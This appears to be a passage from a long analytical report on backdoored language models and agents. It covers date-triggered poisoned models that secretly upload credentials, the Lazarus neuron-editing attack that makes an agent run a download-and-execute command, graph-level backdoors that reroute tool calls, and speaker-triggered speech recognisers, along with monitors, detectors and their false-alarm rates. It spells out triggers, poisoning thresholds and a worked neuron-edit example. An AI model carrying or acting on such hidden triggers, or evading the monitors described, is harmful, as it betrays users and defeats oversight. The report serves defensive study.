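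Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* had already used the year as a trigger, but in a model that only wrote text. In *SilentCall*, their September 2026 follow-up, Pallakonda and colleagues also mention a 2024 experiment by Price and colleagues. In that experiment, news headlines from after the model's training data ended triggered the backdoors, so no one had to state the date.

### The fall in benchmark scores

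Sleeper Cell describes the backdoored models' accuracy on standard benchmarks as "near-nominal". Its own scores only partly support this.

| Test | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 0.84 | 0.82 |
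| The researchers' own command-line tasks | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The description fits the science and reasoning tests, but the 24-point fall on TruthfulQA is large enough that anyone comparing the two models on that test would notice it. Many developers would be more interested in the last row, where the backdoored model was right about twice as often as the original on the work it was supposed to do. Someone choosing a command-line assistant could therefore have preferred the backdoored model.

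The researchers suggested that training the model to deceive had made it less truthful in general, and that defenders could treat a drop in truthfulness as a sign of tampering. However, they did not compare it with a model fine-tuned in the same way on only clean data, and any fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model worse at other things.

*SilentCall* added this comparison and found that alignment benchmarks, which test honesty and safety, did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one. The earlier drop in TruthfulQA scores therefore probably came more from fine-tuning than from the backdoor. A low score can still be a sign that somebody has altered the model, but it is little help in judging whether the change was malicious.

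The claim that poisoned models perform normally was also more accurate for a larger model. On average across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored between 0.1 points lower and 0.6 points higher than the original. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter versions lost about 6 points.

### A larger test and the number of poisoned examples

SilentCall is a separate experiment from Sleeper Cell, though the two papers share the same four authors and basic design. It tested two sizes of model and used 1,000 test conversations for each condition, which makes its rates much more precise than Sleeper Cell's. The six poisoned models produced the malicious call in 99.6% to 99.9% of triggered conversations and in at most 0.6% of the others. When the temperature was zero, none of their replies mentioned the call.

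Between 95% and 97% of the malicious calls appeared alongside the call the user needed. A user would be more likely to notice the rest, which appeared alone and left the requested work undone.

Comparison with the clean model also shows that ordinary fine-tuning accounts for the improvement on command-line tasks. The smaller Qwen3's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 87.7% after clean fine-tuning and to between 88.0% and 88.7% after poisoned fine-tuning, so adding the backdoor did not make the assistant less accurate.

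The researchers then trained the smaller model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered trials. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when nearly half of the training data was poisoned. Once there were enough poisoned examples, adding clean data did not weaken the backdoor. Results near the threshold depended partly on chance, and four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

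Both papers consider an attacker who trains and publishes the model, and who can therefore easily collect 750 examples. An outsider trying to slip that many into another company's fine-tuning data would have more trouble, because somebody might notice hundreds of conversations with the same unexplained upload. The threshold is also specific to this payload and this model. MetaBackdoor needed only 90 poisoned examples to make a model give a chosen label, which is simpler to learn than a complete tool call.

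### Tests in real agent software

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. People mostly use it with OpenAI's models, but Daniel Vaughan's *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) explains that it also works with open-weight models run locally through Ollama or LM Studio. A developer can therefore use Codex CLI with a model that a stranger has fine-tuned.

The security company ProjectDiscovery altered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to steal credentials through a coding agent, and the training cost less than $50. Haryati and Zychlinski call it the most developed demonstration from industry. According to their summary, the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then made Codex download and run a script. The script read the project's settings files, where developers often keep credentials, and sent them to a collection server. ProjectDiscovery reported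 that the trigger worked every time and that clean prompts never activated the backdoor.

This goes further than Sleeper Cell, because a harness that developers actually use carried out the call. The summary leaves out the number of trials, and 100% means much more after a thousand attempts than after ten. It also leaves out whether the credentials were real and which permissions the testers had switched on. For the attack to work, someone must have approved the command or set Codex to run such commands without asking, and the machine must have had outside network access.

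The demonstration also says nothing against OpenAI's models, which played no part in it.

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar test with a much smaller model, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, in an unmodified harness called Pi. The trigger was a request to summarise the day's meetings. An office worker might type this without any prompting from the attacker, so the backdoor would be easy to activate but also easy to discover.

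Chaos Labs trained the model to collect credentials and a transcript of the session and send them to an outside address. The published trace shows only the model requesting to read a settings file, the harness returning a harmless test value, and a final message that the reading is complete. The outside address uses a domain reserved for examples. Chaos Labs gives no success rate and doesn't list the harness's permission settings, so the post shows that the attack can begin in real software but not how reliably it would finish.

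In October 2026, Haryati and Zychlinski of JFrog reported that a behaviour trained into an open-weight model had also leaked a secret from a restricted container, a kind of sandbox.

### Credentials stolen by ordinary malware

Attackers have already stolen credentials from users of coding agents outside the laboratory, but through malicious programs rather than a backdoor in a model's weights. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads linked to malicious npm supply chain attack* describes a package that offered a remote interface for Codex. It worked as advertised for about a month, until an update added code that sent users' Codex login tokens to an attacker's server. One type of token does not expire, so a thief could keep using the victim's account without a password.

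The package had more than 29,000 downloads a week, though that figure doesn't show how many people were harmed. The attacker added the malicious code only to the version that people installed, so the public source code stayed clean throughout and checking it would not have revealed the attack.

In October 2026, an attacker published a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which connects the agent to a code editor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the attacker's code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The code installed a key meant to let the attacker log in remotely and opened a connection to the attacker's server. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The attacker could use these names to judge which machines were worth entering.

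The extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Cursor said it affected at most 5,000 users. On many of these users' machines, the attacker's key would not have worked because the remote login service was off and the extension lacked permission to turn it on.

Like the malicious model files on Hugging Face, both attacks used ordinary code, so an attacker who wants credentials today may have little reason to backdoor a model. But security companies found both programs by reading their code, and they could not find a backdoor in a model's weights that way.

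### Checking each tool call before it runs

A backdoored agent that steals credentials directly still has to make a tool call. In SilentCall, the reply to the user always looked harmless, but the list of tool calls showed the upload.

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor to catch such calls and released it as open source. A small, fast classifier rates every call safe, worrying or critical. If the rating is critical, a larger language model checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the call. The command alone is often not enough to decide, since a file upload may or may not be what the user asked for.

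The researchers tested several versions on 10,007 shell calls.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5 (2 billion parameters) | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

They recommend the middle version. If an agent makes 200 calls a day, this version would flag three or four legitimate ones, which most developers could probably tolerate. The classifier alone would flag about 33, and people who see that many false alarms tend to approve everything.

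The delay should be shorter in practice. The published rates imply that nearly a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the slower model. In normal use, the slower model would receive roughly one call in six.

Every malicious call in the test contained the same upload, so the 100% detection rate shows only how consistently the monitor catches one payload. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how many different payloads it would catch. The classifier had not seen the test payload in training, which is somewhat encouraging. An attacker who knew about the monitor would presumably try something that looked more like normal work.

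Two other methods detected the backdoor. The first runs the model at a high temperature, where it sometimes produces the malicious call without the trigger. Anyone with the weights can do this, but they need a way to recognise a suspicious call. The second trains a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect model and compares the two sets of weights. The researchers consider this practical for a model hub but not for an ordinary user, who would rarely know the recipe.

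Sleeper Cell also recommends that a person confirm sensitive commands. This helps only if the harness shows that person the commands themselves, not just the model's description of its work.

### Code that lets an attacker in later

None of these checks helps much if the agent never contacts the attacker. A backdoored model can instead write a program with a security flaw, and the only tool call is an ordinary file edit. The attack can therefore start on a machine with no internet connection. The flaw becomes dangerous when somebody installs the program where outsiders can reach it.

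Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, tried poisoning a model in July 2026. The French news report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes her account of how she began. She fine-tuned the model to change how it wrote variable names in JavaScript, and it used the new style even when she told it to use the old one. She then made it write dangerous code.

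According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably produce code with a remote code execution flaw, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine where the program is installed. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

The ten examples in Paxton-Fear's experiment and the 750 in SilentCall are not directly comparable, because the two experiments trained different behaviors. SilentCall's model had to produce one exact call in a certain year and suppress it in every other, with clean examples pulling the other way. Neither news report gives the number of clean examples in Paxton-Fear's training data or describes a trigger. If the model wrote the flaw into every suitable program, it did not have a backdoor in the strict sense, which requires a trigger. That behavior would be easier to teach, and a buyer who ran a security scanner over a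 few sample programs would be more likely to find it.

Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to poison, but the reports include no numbers for this. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters.

In a more detailed test from the security company AISLE, Mada backdoored five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with between 8 and 117 billion parameters (*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*). The trigger was the project that the code belonged to. When a model repaired a bug in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), it also inserted one line of its own, which it didn't do when repairing other projects.

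The extra line was harmless and only wrote a word to the system's log. Mada wanted to show that the model could insert something at the right moment, but he didn't want to publish a dangerous example. He then gave each model the same 941 repair tasks.

| Code to repair | Tasks | Extra line inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files whose names appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Four Linux kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
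| Other operating systems and programs in C | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and repairs from real projects | 166 | 0% |

All five models had these results and made the correct repair every time. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours, and the computing cost about $30.

The 463 tasks on unfamiliar kernel code come from four files, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Mada says that the models recognised the kernel from file paths and coding style. The tasks included both, so the results don't show how much each contributed, and a model that relied mainly on the path might miss kernel code copied elsewhere. This would hardly matter to an attacker, because kernel developers leave the files where they are.

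This kind of trigger targets the attack more precisely than a date does. Only people who work on the chosen project activate it, so even thorough tests on a company's own unrelated code show nothing unusual. Mada therefore advises testing a model on the kinds of projects an attacker would most want to reach.

Mada argues that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is gone would approve the altered repair. That may be true of a hurried reviewer, but he did not test any reviewers. Anyone who reads the whole change could also easily see a stray log message. A real attacker would need a flaw that looks like normal code and still works in whatever function the model is repairing. Mada expects a model could learn to write such flaws, but his experiment doesn't test this.

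Neither Paxton-Fear nor Mada reports an outsider entering a machine. Paxton-Fear's model produced code that an attacker could exploit, and Mada's models produced only a marker. Before an attacker could break in, the developer would have to accept the code and install it on a system that outsiders can reach, and the attacker would have to find that system. Finding it could be difficult, because someone who publishes a model on a public hub doesn't normally learn who downloaded it or what they built with it. The search would be much easier if the flaw were in the Linux kernel, because the attacker could check the public source code for it, and a very large number of machines would run the flawed code.

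## Lazarus: a few edited neurons that make an agent run an attacker's command

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft got an already trained model to write a malicious command by changing fewer than ten of its neurons. Their method, Lazarus, uses neurons that previously did almost nothing. Microsoft announced the work on 10 November in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). By comparison, Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 poisoned examples to train a small model to make one malicious tool call.

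The attacker must be able to change the model's weights file, but does not need to control the victim's harness, system prompt or computer. An attacker could publish an altered copy of a popular open-weight model, or an employee with access to a company's own models could alter them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* adds that an outsider could get the same access through a hacked account, development pipeline or storage system.

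Zeng and colleagues describe the edit as needing no model training. They did not train the whole model, but for their main results they also optimised the few chosen neurons for several hundred steps. Backdoors made by editing weights are not new, and the researchers cite earlier edits to image classifiers and language models, including Mithril's planted falsehood. Their own edit makes the model write an exact sequence of tokens that a harness will accept as an action.

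### How one neuron can decide the next token

A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. At the end, the model uses the list to score every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next.

Most layers contain a feed-forward block, which is made up of thousands of neurons. Each neuron reads the same list, h, and adds its own contribution, so the block's output is a sum:

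output = a₁(h)·d₁ + a₂(h)·d₂ + … + a_N(h)·d_N

Here d is a fixed list of numbers that determines what a neuron adds, and a(h) is how strongly it adds it for the current text. In a common design, the strength is

a(h) = silu(g·h) × (u·h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The lists g and u are also weights. The function silu acts as a gate. Its output is close to zero when g·h is strongly negative and almost equal to g·h when g·h is large and positive.

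As an invented example, suppose h has only two numbers. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 if the trigger has appeared and 0 otherwise. The attacker sets g to (−8, 12) and u to (1, 1). On ordinary text, g·h is −8, the gate gives about −0.003, and u·h is 1, so the neuron's strength is −0.003. Once the trigger has appeared, g·h is 4, the gate gives 3.93, and u·h is 2, so the strength is 7.86.

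Suppose also that the neuron's d adds one point to the score of the token "fetch" per unit of strength and doesn't change any other score. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the model had only three tokens to choose from, the result would be as follows.

| Token | Score without the neuron | Probability on ordinary text | Probability with the trigger |
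|---|---|---|---|
| test | 5 | 87.6% | 5.4% |
| list | 3 | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| fetch | 0 | 0.6% | 93.9% |

The neuron changes the probability of "fetch" by less than a hundredth of a percentage point on ordinary text, but when the trigger is present, it turns the least likely token into the most likely one.

Real models use thousands of numbers and rescale them before scoring the tokens, and no single number corresponds neatly to whether the trigger has appeared. The edit can work only if the model's internal numbers already differ between texts with and without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers, which could often distinguish the two. The classifiers did better than chance even when the text was cut off just before the trigger, so an edited neuron might respond partly to the kind of task and not only to the trigger.

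The attacker also needs neurons that the model can do without. The researchers found many in the last feed-forward block, which they chose to edit because it has the most direct effect on the next token. When they switched off 128 dormant neurons there in two of their models, next-token probabilities shifted by an average of at most about 2%.

### Why a short command is enough

Each edited neuron supplies one token, so seven neurons can produce about seven tokens. To produce a whole command, the attacker edits several neurons, each of which responds to the trigger together with the part of the command the model has already written.

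This limits the length of the command but not the damage, because a few tokens are enough to fetch and run a much longer program from the attacker's server. That program could search the machine for access keys and send them out while the model resumed its normal task.

The trigger can be in the user's request or in something the agent encounters later, such as a tool's output. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the trigger is the name of a company's production database, which appears on the screen while the agent is running tests. The user never mentioned the database, but the attacker's neurons respond to its name, which indicates that the agent has reached a valuable system. A date can also be the trigger, as in Sleeper Cell.

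### Success rates on three models

The researchers tested the attack on three open-weight models: NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B (which specialises in command-line work), Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The models have 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters respectively. In the main tests, the payload was a command that printed a harmless marker. The table shows results for triggers that appeared in a tool's output or in the agent's own text.

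| Model | Neurons edited | Recorded sessions used for the edit | Attack success rate | False triggers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0 |
| Nemotron | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0 |
| Qwen | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0 |
| Qwen | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0 |

The attacker changed fewer than one in 1,700 of the more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron's last block. Only 7 of the 23 sessions contained the trigger. More data mainly helped keep Nemotron's ordinary predictions unchanged, but with Qwen it also made the attack much more reliable.

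For Gemma, the success rate was 98.7% with a trigger in the request and 100% with one that appeared later. Both figures may be too high because they come from the validation data, which the researchers used to choose their settings. Qwen's success rate with the later trigger fell from 98.2% on its validation data to 83.7% in the final test.

The Qwen results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that Qwen and Gemma are "equally vulnerable". Nemotron's higher success rate also doesn't show that small models are more vulnerable, because it may come from an easier test. The researchers prepared and tested the Nemotron edit with the same agent program, while the tests of the larger models, Qwen and Gemma, included a program not used to prepare their edits.

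The researchers also chose unusually common triggers, ordinary words that appeared in about half of the recorded agent sessions. This gave them many sessions with the trigger and many without it, but a tester would set off such a trigger almost immediately.

Most of the sessions had at most two calls to the model. The researchers repeated the test with up to eight calls, and the attack's success rate on Nemotron stayed at 98.6% or higher. They suggest that the attack on Qwen, and one version of the attack on Gemma, might need more data or longer optimisation to work better at that length. Agents often take far more than eight steps to finish a real task.

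### How well the edited models behaved otherwise

The researchers saw no false triggers in 2,169 trigger-free Nemotron sessions, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. In those tests, they gave the model a recorded session and the correct beginning of the command, then checked whether its top choice for each next token was right, rather than letting it write freely.

In a more realistic test, Nemotron wrote its own responses and received real output from its tools. The attack succeeded 98.9% of the time when the trigger was in the request and 98.7% of the time when it appeared later. The attack designed for the later trigger also produced the command in 0.14% of sessions without a trigger, or about three of 2,169. At that rate, a developer who ran 20 sessions a day, five days a week, would see an unexplained command about once every seven weeks. The paper's summary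 reports only the tests without false triggers.

The edited Qwen models did slightly worse than the original on most of the benchmarks. On the 2025 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, the original averaged 61.7% correct across attempts, and the two edited versions averaged 57.5% and 60.4%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. The four-task gap could be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per task. Zeng and colleagues describe the backdoor as invisible to benchmarks. That slightly overstates the result, but few buyers would reject a model over differences this small.

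### Agents that expect a different format

Because the command has to match the harness's format, Zeng and colleagues tested whether one edit could work with several harnesses. They prepared a version of Qwen with examples in 15 formats and tested it on three agent programs. The command deleted a decoy folder, and the model had to get every token right, including the brackets and punctuation around the command.

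| Agent program | Format used to prepare the edit | Triggered sessions | Exact actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 131 | 74.8% |
| terminus-2 | Yes | 130 | 26.2% |
| swe-agent | No | 55 | 40.0% |

The 40% for the unfamiliar format is 22 sessions out of 55, so the true rate could be from about 28% to 53%. The 40% is higher than the rate for terminus-2, whose format the researchers had used. In 88 of the 96 terminus-2 failures, the model got the whole command right but made a mistake in the surrounding punctuation, so a strict format can be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar one.

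This version also needed 60 edited neurons, so the paper's claim of "fewer than ten" does not apply to it. Sixty neurons are still a tiny part of the model, but the attacker has to choose between a very small edit made for one harness and a larger, less reliable edit that works with several.

The attacker may need only one success in many attempts, as in the experiment of Hu and colleagues, so a 40% success rate could be enough. But each failure carries a risk, because a malformed command may show up in the agent's log.

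### The server-repair demonstration

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes the most lifelike demonstration. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, edited ten neurons in Nemotron and gave the agent a faulty web server to repair. The agent worked normally for three turns. The server then returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the model's next command was to download a script from outside and run it.

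An error like this is common in server repair, so a careful tester would probably run into it too.

The demonstration shows that an edited model can produce the command during a real task. TechRadar does not report how many attempts were made or what the script did. A complete intrusion would also require the machine to reach the attacker's server, the script to find something valuable, and the attacker to receive it.

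The percentages in the paper cover even less of this sequence. They measure how often the model wrote a harmless command, so a success rate of 98.8% does not mean an attacker would get into 98.8% of the machines. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in which triggered models act freely from start to finish. Their comparison of such an attack to a remote login would not hold for an agent whose harness blocks unknown addresses or asks the user for approval.

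### The detector and its false alarms

An edited neuron has to add enough to the scores to overcome the model's normal choice, as "fetch" had to overcome a five-point deficit in the invented example. This tends to leave unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that estimates how likely it is that someone has edited a checkpoint. It uses five measurements of the last feed-forward block, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large for that block and whether its contribution favours a single token. The detector doesn't need the original model or a guess at the trigger, whereas the scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) looks for trigger phrases.

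The researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones and set aside about a third for testing. The detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited test checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only 31 clean checkpoints in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%.

A false-alarm rate of 9.7% may be tolerable for a company that checks a few models, but not for a public hub where nearly all models are clean. Suppose that one checkpoint in 10,000 has such an edit. The chance that a flagged checkpoint is really an edited one is then

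(0.0001 × 0.914) / (0.0001 × 0.914 + 0.9999 × 0.097) ≈ 0.00094

or about one in 1,060. In a collection of 10,000 checkpoints, the detector would flag around 970 clean ones and would probably, but not certainly, flag the edited one too. If it had checked the 1.4 million models that users added to Hugging Face in 2025, it would have raised about 136,000 false alarms.

Nobody knows the real share of edited checkpoints, so one in 10,000 is an assumption. If the share were ten times higher, about one in 107 flagged checkpoints would be edited, still too few to justify a hub removing every flagged model. The detector would be more useful for choosing which models to inspect more closely.

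The researchers also asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect each of the 217 checkpoints. The two auditing models could examine the weights and run the checkpoint for up to two hours, but they had no original to compare it with.

| Auditor | Edited checkpoints called edited | Edited checkpoints called clean | Clean checkpoints called edited | Clean checkpoints called clean |
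|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no decision. Astra reached no decision on almost all of the clean checkpoints, so it could raise suspicion but never clear a model. Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean checkpoints, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones, which could give a buyer false confidence.

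Both auditors raised far fewer false alarms than the detector. If one checkpoint in 10,000 were edited, about one in 130 of the checkpoints Astra flagged would be edited. But Astra's false-alarm rate is based on a single mistake. Inspecting every upload for two hours would also be expensive for a hub.

In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint and recovered the payload, but the researchers disclose that its instructions included an example that happened to name one of those neurons. In a second session, Claude wrongly reported tampering in the clean version of the same model.

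All of these tests used one kind of edit on three base models, and the detector was trained on other edited versions of the same models. The results therefore don't show how it would perform on an unfamiliar model or against a different attack.

### What the original weights add

Anyone who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's. If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy, every difference should be zero, and even one altered neuron would stand out. This comparison doesn't depend on whether a neuron looks unusual, so unusual but harmless neurons in the original no longer cause false alarms.

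The comparison is harder if someone has legitimately fine-tuned or compressed the model, because this changes many weights. According to Help Net Security, fine-tuning tends to spread small changes across the model, while an implant makes large changes to a few neurons. An investigator can therefore look for a few neurons that changed much more than the rest. This again requires judgement, and the researchers did not measure how often it would find a backdoor in a fine-tuned model.

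Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires this comparison, and that AI auditors working without the original can't prove a model safe. For this reason, Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model before using it and after every update. Zeng and colleagues also recommend digital signatures, which let a user check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

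As with checksums, neither method helps if somebody edited the weights before the first release.

### Claude Code's part in the discovery

The central idea is that an attacker could edit dormant neurons one by one and chain them to produce several tokens. Zeng and colleagues write that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered this autonomously in February 2026 while running the Claude Opus 4.5 model.

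Claude worked "autonomously" on a problem that a person had chosen. According to TechRadar, Papailiopoulos had asked it to investigate whether somebody could backdoor a model without retraining it, and Claude found a solution and refined it over several experiments. The researchers then told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, and spent the following months working out the mathematics, testing the attack on more models and building defences.

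Editing individual neurons used to require specialist knowledge, and the researchers conclude that coding assistants reduce how much is needed. But they were experts who could recognise a promising result, so their experience doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

### Objections and the lack of known attacks

Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, thinks the research justifies preparation, but says its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he calls "sleeper agent" a cinematic name for a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a product before it reaches the customer. He also complains that Microsoft recommends AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs.

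Kirkwood's complaint about missing rates applies to Microsoft's article but not to the paper, which reports them. Those rates support his doubts about using the method on a large scale. He also objects that finding experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an edit designed to evade it. The researchers don't address this, since they tested their detector only on their own type of edit.

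His colleague Gabrielle Hempel is more worried. She told ITPro that hidden malicious functions are not new in security, but that they matter more now that companies let AI systems run commands and use sensitive information. The two views are compatible because the paper's opening describes an attacker who gains access to the user's credentials and machine, which is more than the researchers measured, but the part they measured worked very reliably on at least one model.

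Microsoft has not seen any attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security and ITPro. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used it, because few people had a reason to look for altered neurons until recently.

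## Backdoors outside the language model's weights: altered tool calls and altered speech transcripts

An attacker can steer an agent without changing its language model's weights. Comparing those weights with the original's, which exposes an edit like Lazarus, would not reveal such an attack. In January 2026, HiddenLayer, the company that identified the fake Privacy Filter, demonstrated a backdoor that rerouted an agent's web requests through another server. In October, researchers at Imperial College London altered a speech recogniser so that it produced false transcripts when one particular person spoke, and unaltered agents acted on those transcripts and sent money. Other researchers have hidden instructions in the chat template that comes with a model.

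### Extra steps in the computational graph

Some model files store a computational graph, which lists the operations the model performs and records which results feed into which later operations. Each operation is simple, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or checking whether two values are equal. The weights are numbers that some of these operations use. ONNX, a common format for running finished models, stores both the graph and the weights, and an attacker can edit one without the other, for example by adding operations to the graph.

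*Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes how HiddenLayer backdoored an ONNX version of Phi-4, a Microsoft model that can call tools, by adding operations to it. Before each token, these operations check whether the model is inside a tool call and about to write a web address. If so, they force the model to write the address of the attacker's server, one token at a time, by raising the score of each required token far above the rest. The model then adds the address it would otherwise have used, so that the server can forward the request there.

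Lazarus also raised the scores of chosen tokens, but its neurons responded to patterns in the model's internal numbers, which vary from text to text. The added operations test exact conditions, so they should work whenever those conditions hold. Unlike the code in the malicious model files that opened remote shells, these operations only do arithmetic and can't open a connection themselves. The harness opens it when it carries out the altered call.

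The backdoor activates when the model tries to open a web address, so the attacker does not need to plant a phrase or wait for a certain topic. But anyone who had the agent fetch a single page and then read the tool call would see an unfamiliar address. The backdoor stays hidden only because, as Divyanshu notes, most interfaces don't show users the details of tool calls.

### What the attacker's server can see and change

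In HiddenLayer's demonstration, a user asked for the content of a public test page. The attacker's server logged the request, forwarded it and returned the page, so the user saw the expected content and no error. The backdoor changes the destination of a request the user wanted, so it adds no tool calls, whereas Back-Reveal made an extra request to send data out.

The server receives the full address, anything else the agent sends with the request, and the page that comes back. Some addresses, such as certain links to files in cloud storage, contain a temporary access key, so anyone who logs the address gets the key. Divyanshu adds that passwords sent elsewhere in the request could pass through the server. This depends on the harness, because one that attaches a password only to requests for a named service would not send it to an unknown address.

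Divyanshu also suggests that an attacker could use the logs to map a company's internal services. The attacker would learn the services' addresses, but a server outside the company usually can't reach them, so these requests would fail and somebody might investigate.

The server can also change the reply. In a second demonstration, it added a hidden instruction to the page it returned. The user had asked which address the agent fetched, and the model named the genuine site. This part of the attack is prompt injection, but the backdoor ensures that the injected text reaches the model.

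Divyanshu does not report the number of attempts or the success rate. HiddenLayer sells a scanner that, according to the article, detects this backdoor, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but not how it would perform in a busy agent that uses many tools.

The article's claim that the backdoor survives fine-tuning has less support. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, made the same claim for HiddenLayer's technique in general, but Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, say they did not test this on language models and rely on earlier work with an image-recognition network. The claim is plausible because fine-tuning normally changes the weights and not the graph, but Divyanshu gives no results for Phi-4.

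Schulz and colleagues did measure how often a different payload worked, one that switched off a model's refusals when a trigger phrase appeared. It succeeded on 62% of harmful requests to Phi-3 and 70% of those to Llama 3.2, compared with none for the original models. Responses took about 1.2% longer, too little for a user to notice.

Researchers who don't sell scanners have also shown that an altered graph can leak data. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), by Küchler, Petrov and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, describes an attack that exploits batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to save time. The attacker sends a request containing a trigger, and the altered graph copies another user's answer into the attacker's reply. The attacker doesn't need an agent or a tool call, but can't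 choose whose request ends up in the same batch.

Küchler and colleagues also built a program that checks whether a graph keeps users' data separate, and ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. The program proved 361 of them safe for the input sizes tested and found that 269 let some information pass between users. Those leaks came from a common method of compressing numbers, not an attack, and the researchers think they would be difficult to exploit.

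### A speech recogniser that responds to one voice

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech recognisers of the kind voice assistants use. The backdoor activates when one chosen person speaks, whatever they say. The attacker must alter the recogniser during fine-tuning and have recordings of the target, but does not have to do anything once the model is in use.

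The recogniser's internal numbers carry information about who is speaking, even though the transcript doesn't show it. The researchers first trained the recogniser to distinguish speakers better, then to produce the attacker's output for one speaker and normal transcripts for everyone else. For each target they used two minutes of real audio and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. For the main target, the actress Judi Dench, adding the cloned speech raised the attack success rate from 72.6% to 90.2%.

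In the first test, the recogniser had to replace the target's words with a fixed phrase. The researchers tested it on real recordings from sessions they had not used in training. The table shows averages over three training runs for the medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser.

| Target | Attack success rate | Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) | False trigger rate |
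|---|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2% | 14.3 | 1.7% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7% | 6.6 | 0% |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% | 17.6 | 0% |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2% | 11.5 | 0.8% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% | 25.1 | 0% |

Dench's 90% is therefore not typical of the five. The differences between speakers are also uncertain, because results varied so much from run to run. Patel's voice doesn't seem unusually hard to target. He had the lowest rate here, but with the large version of Whisper his rate was 96.0%, higher than those of Sheen, Gosling and Watts.

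False triggers were more common for people who sounded like the target. The rate rose to 10.9% for the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to Watts's. Limiting the audio to the frequency range of a telephone line cut Dench's average success rate to 53.2%, with very large differences between runs.

The altered recogniser was also less accurate for everyone else. On a standard test that the researchers had not used in training, the share of words Whisper got wrong rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a buyer who compared it with the original would notice. On the same test, the error rate of NVIDIA's Parakeet recogniser rose much less, from 9.2% to 10.3%, and its attack success rate for Dench was 97.0%.

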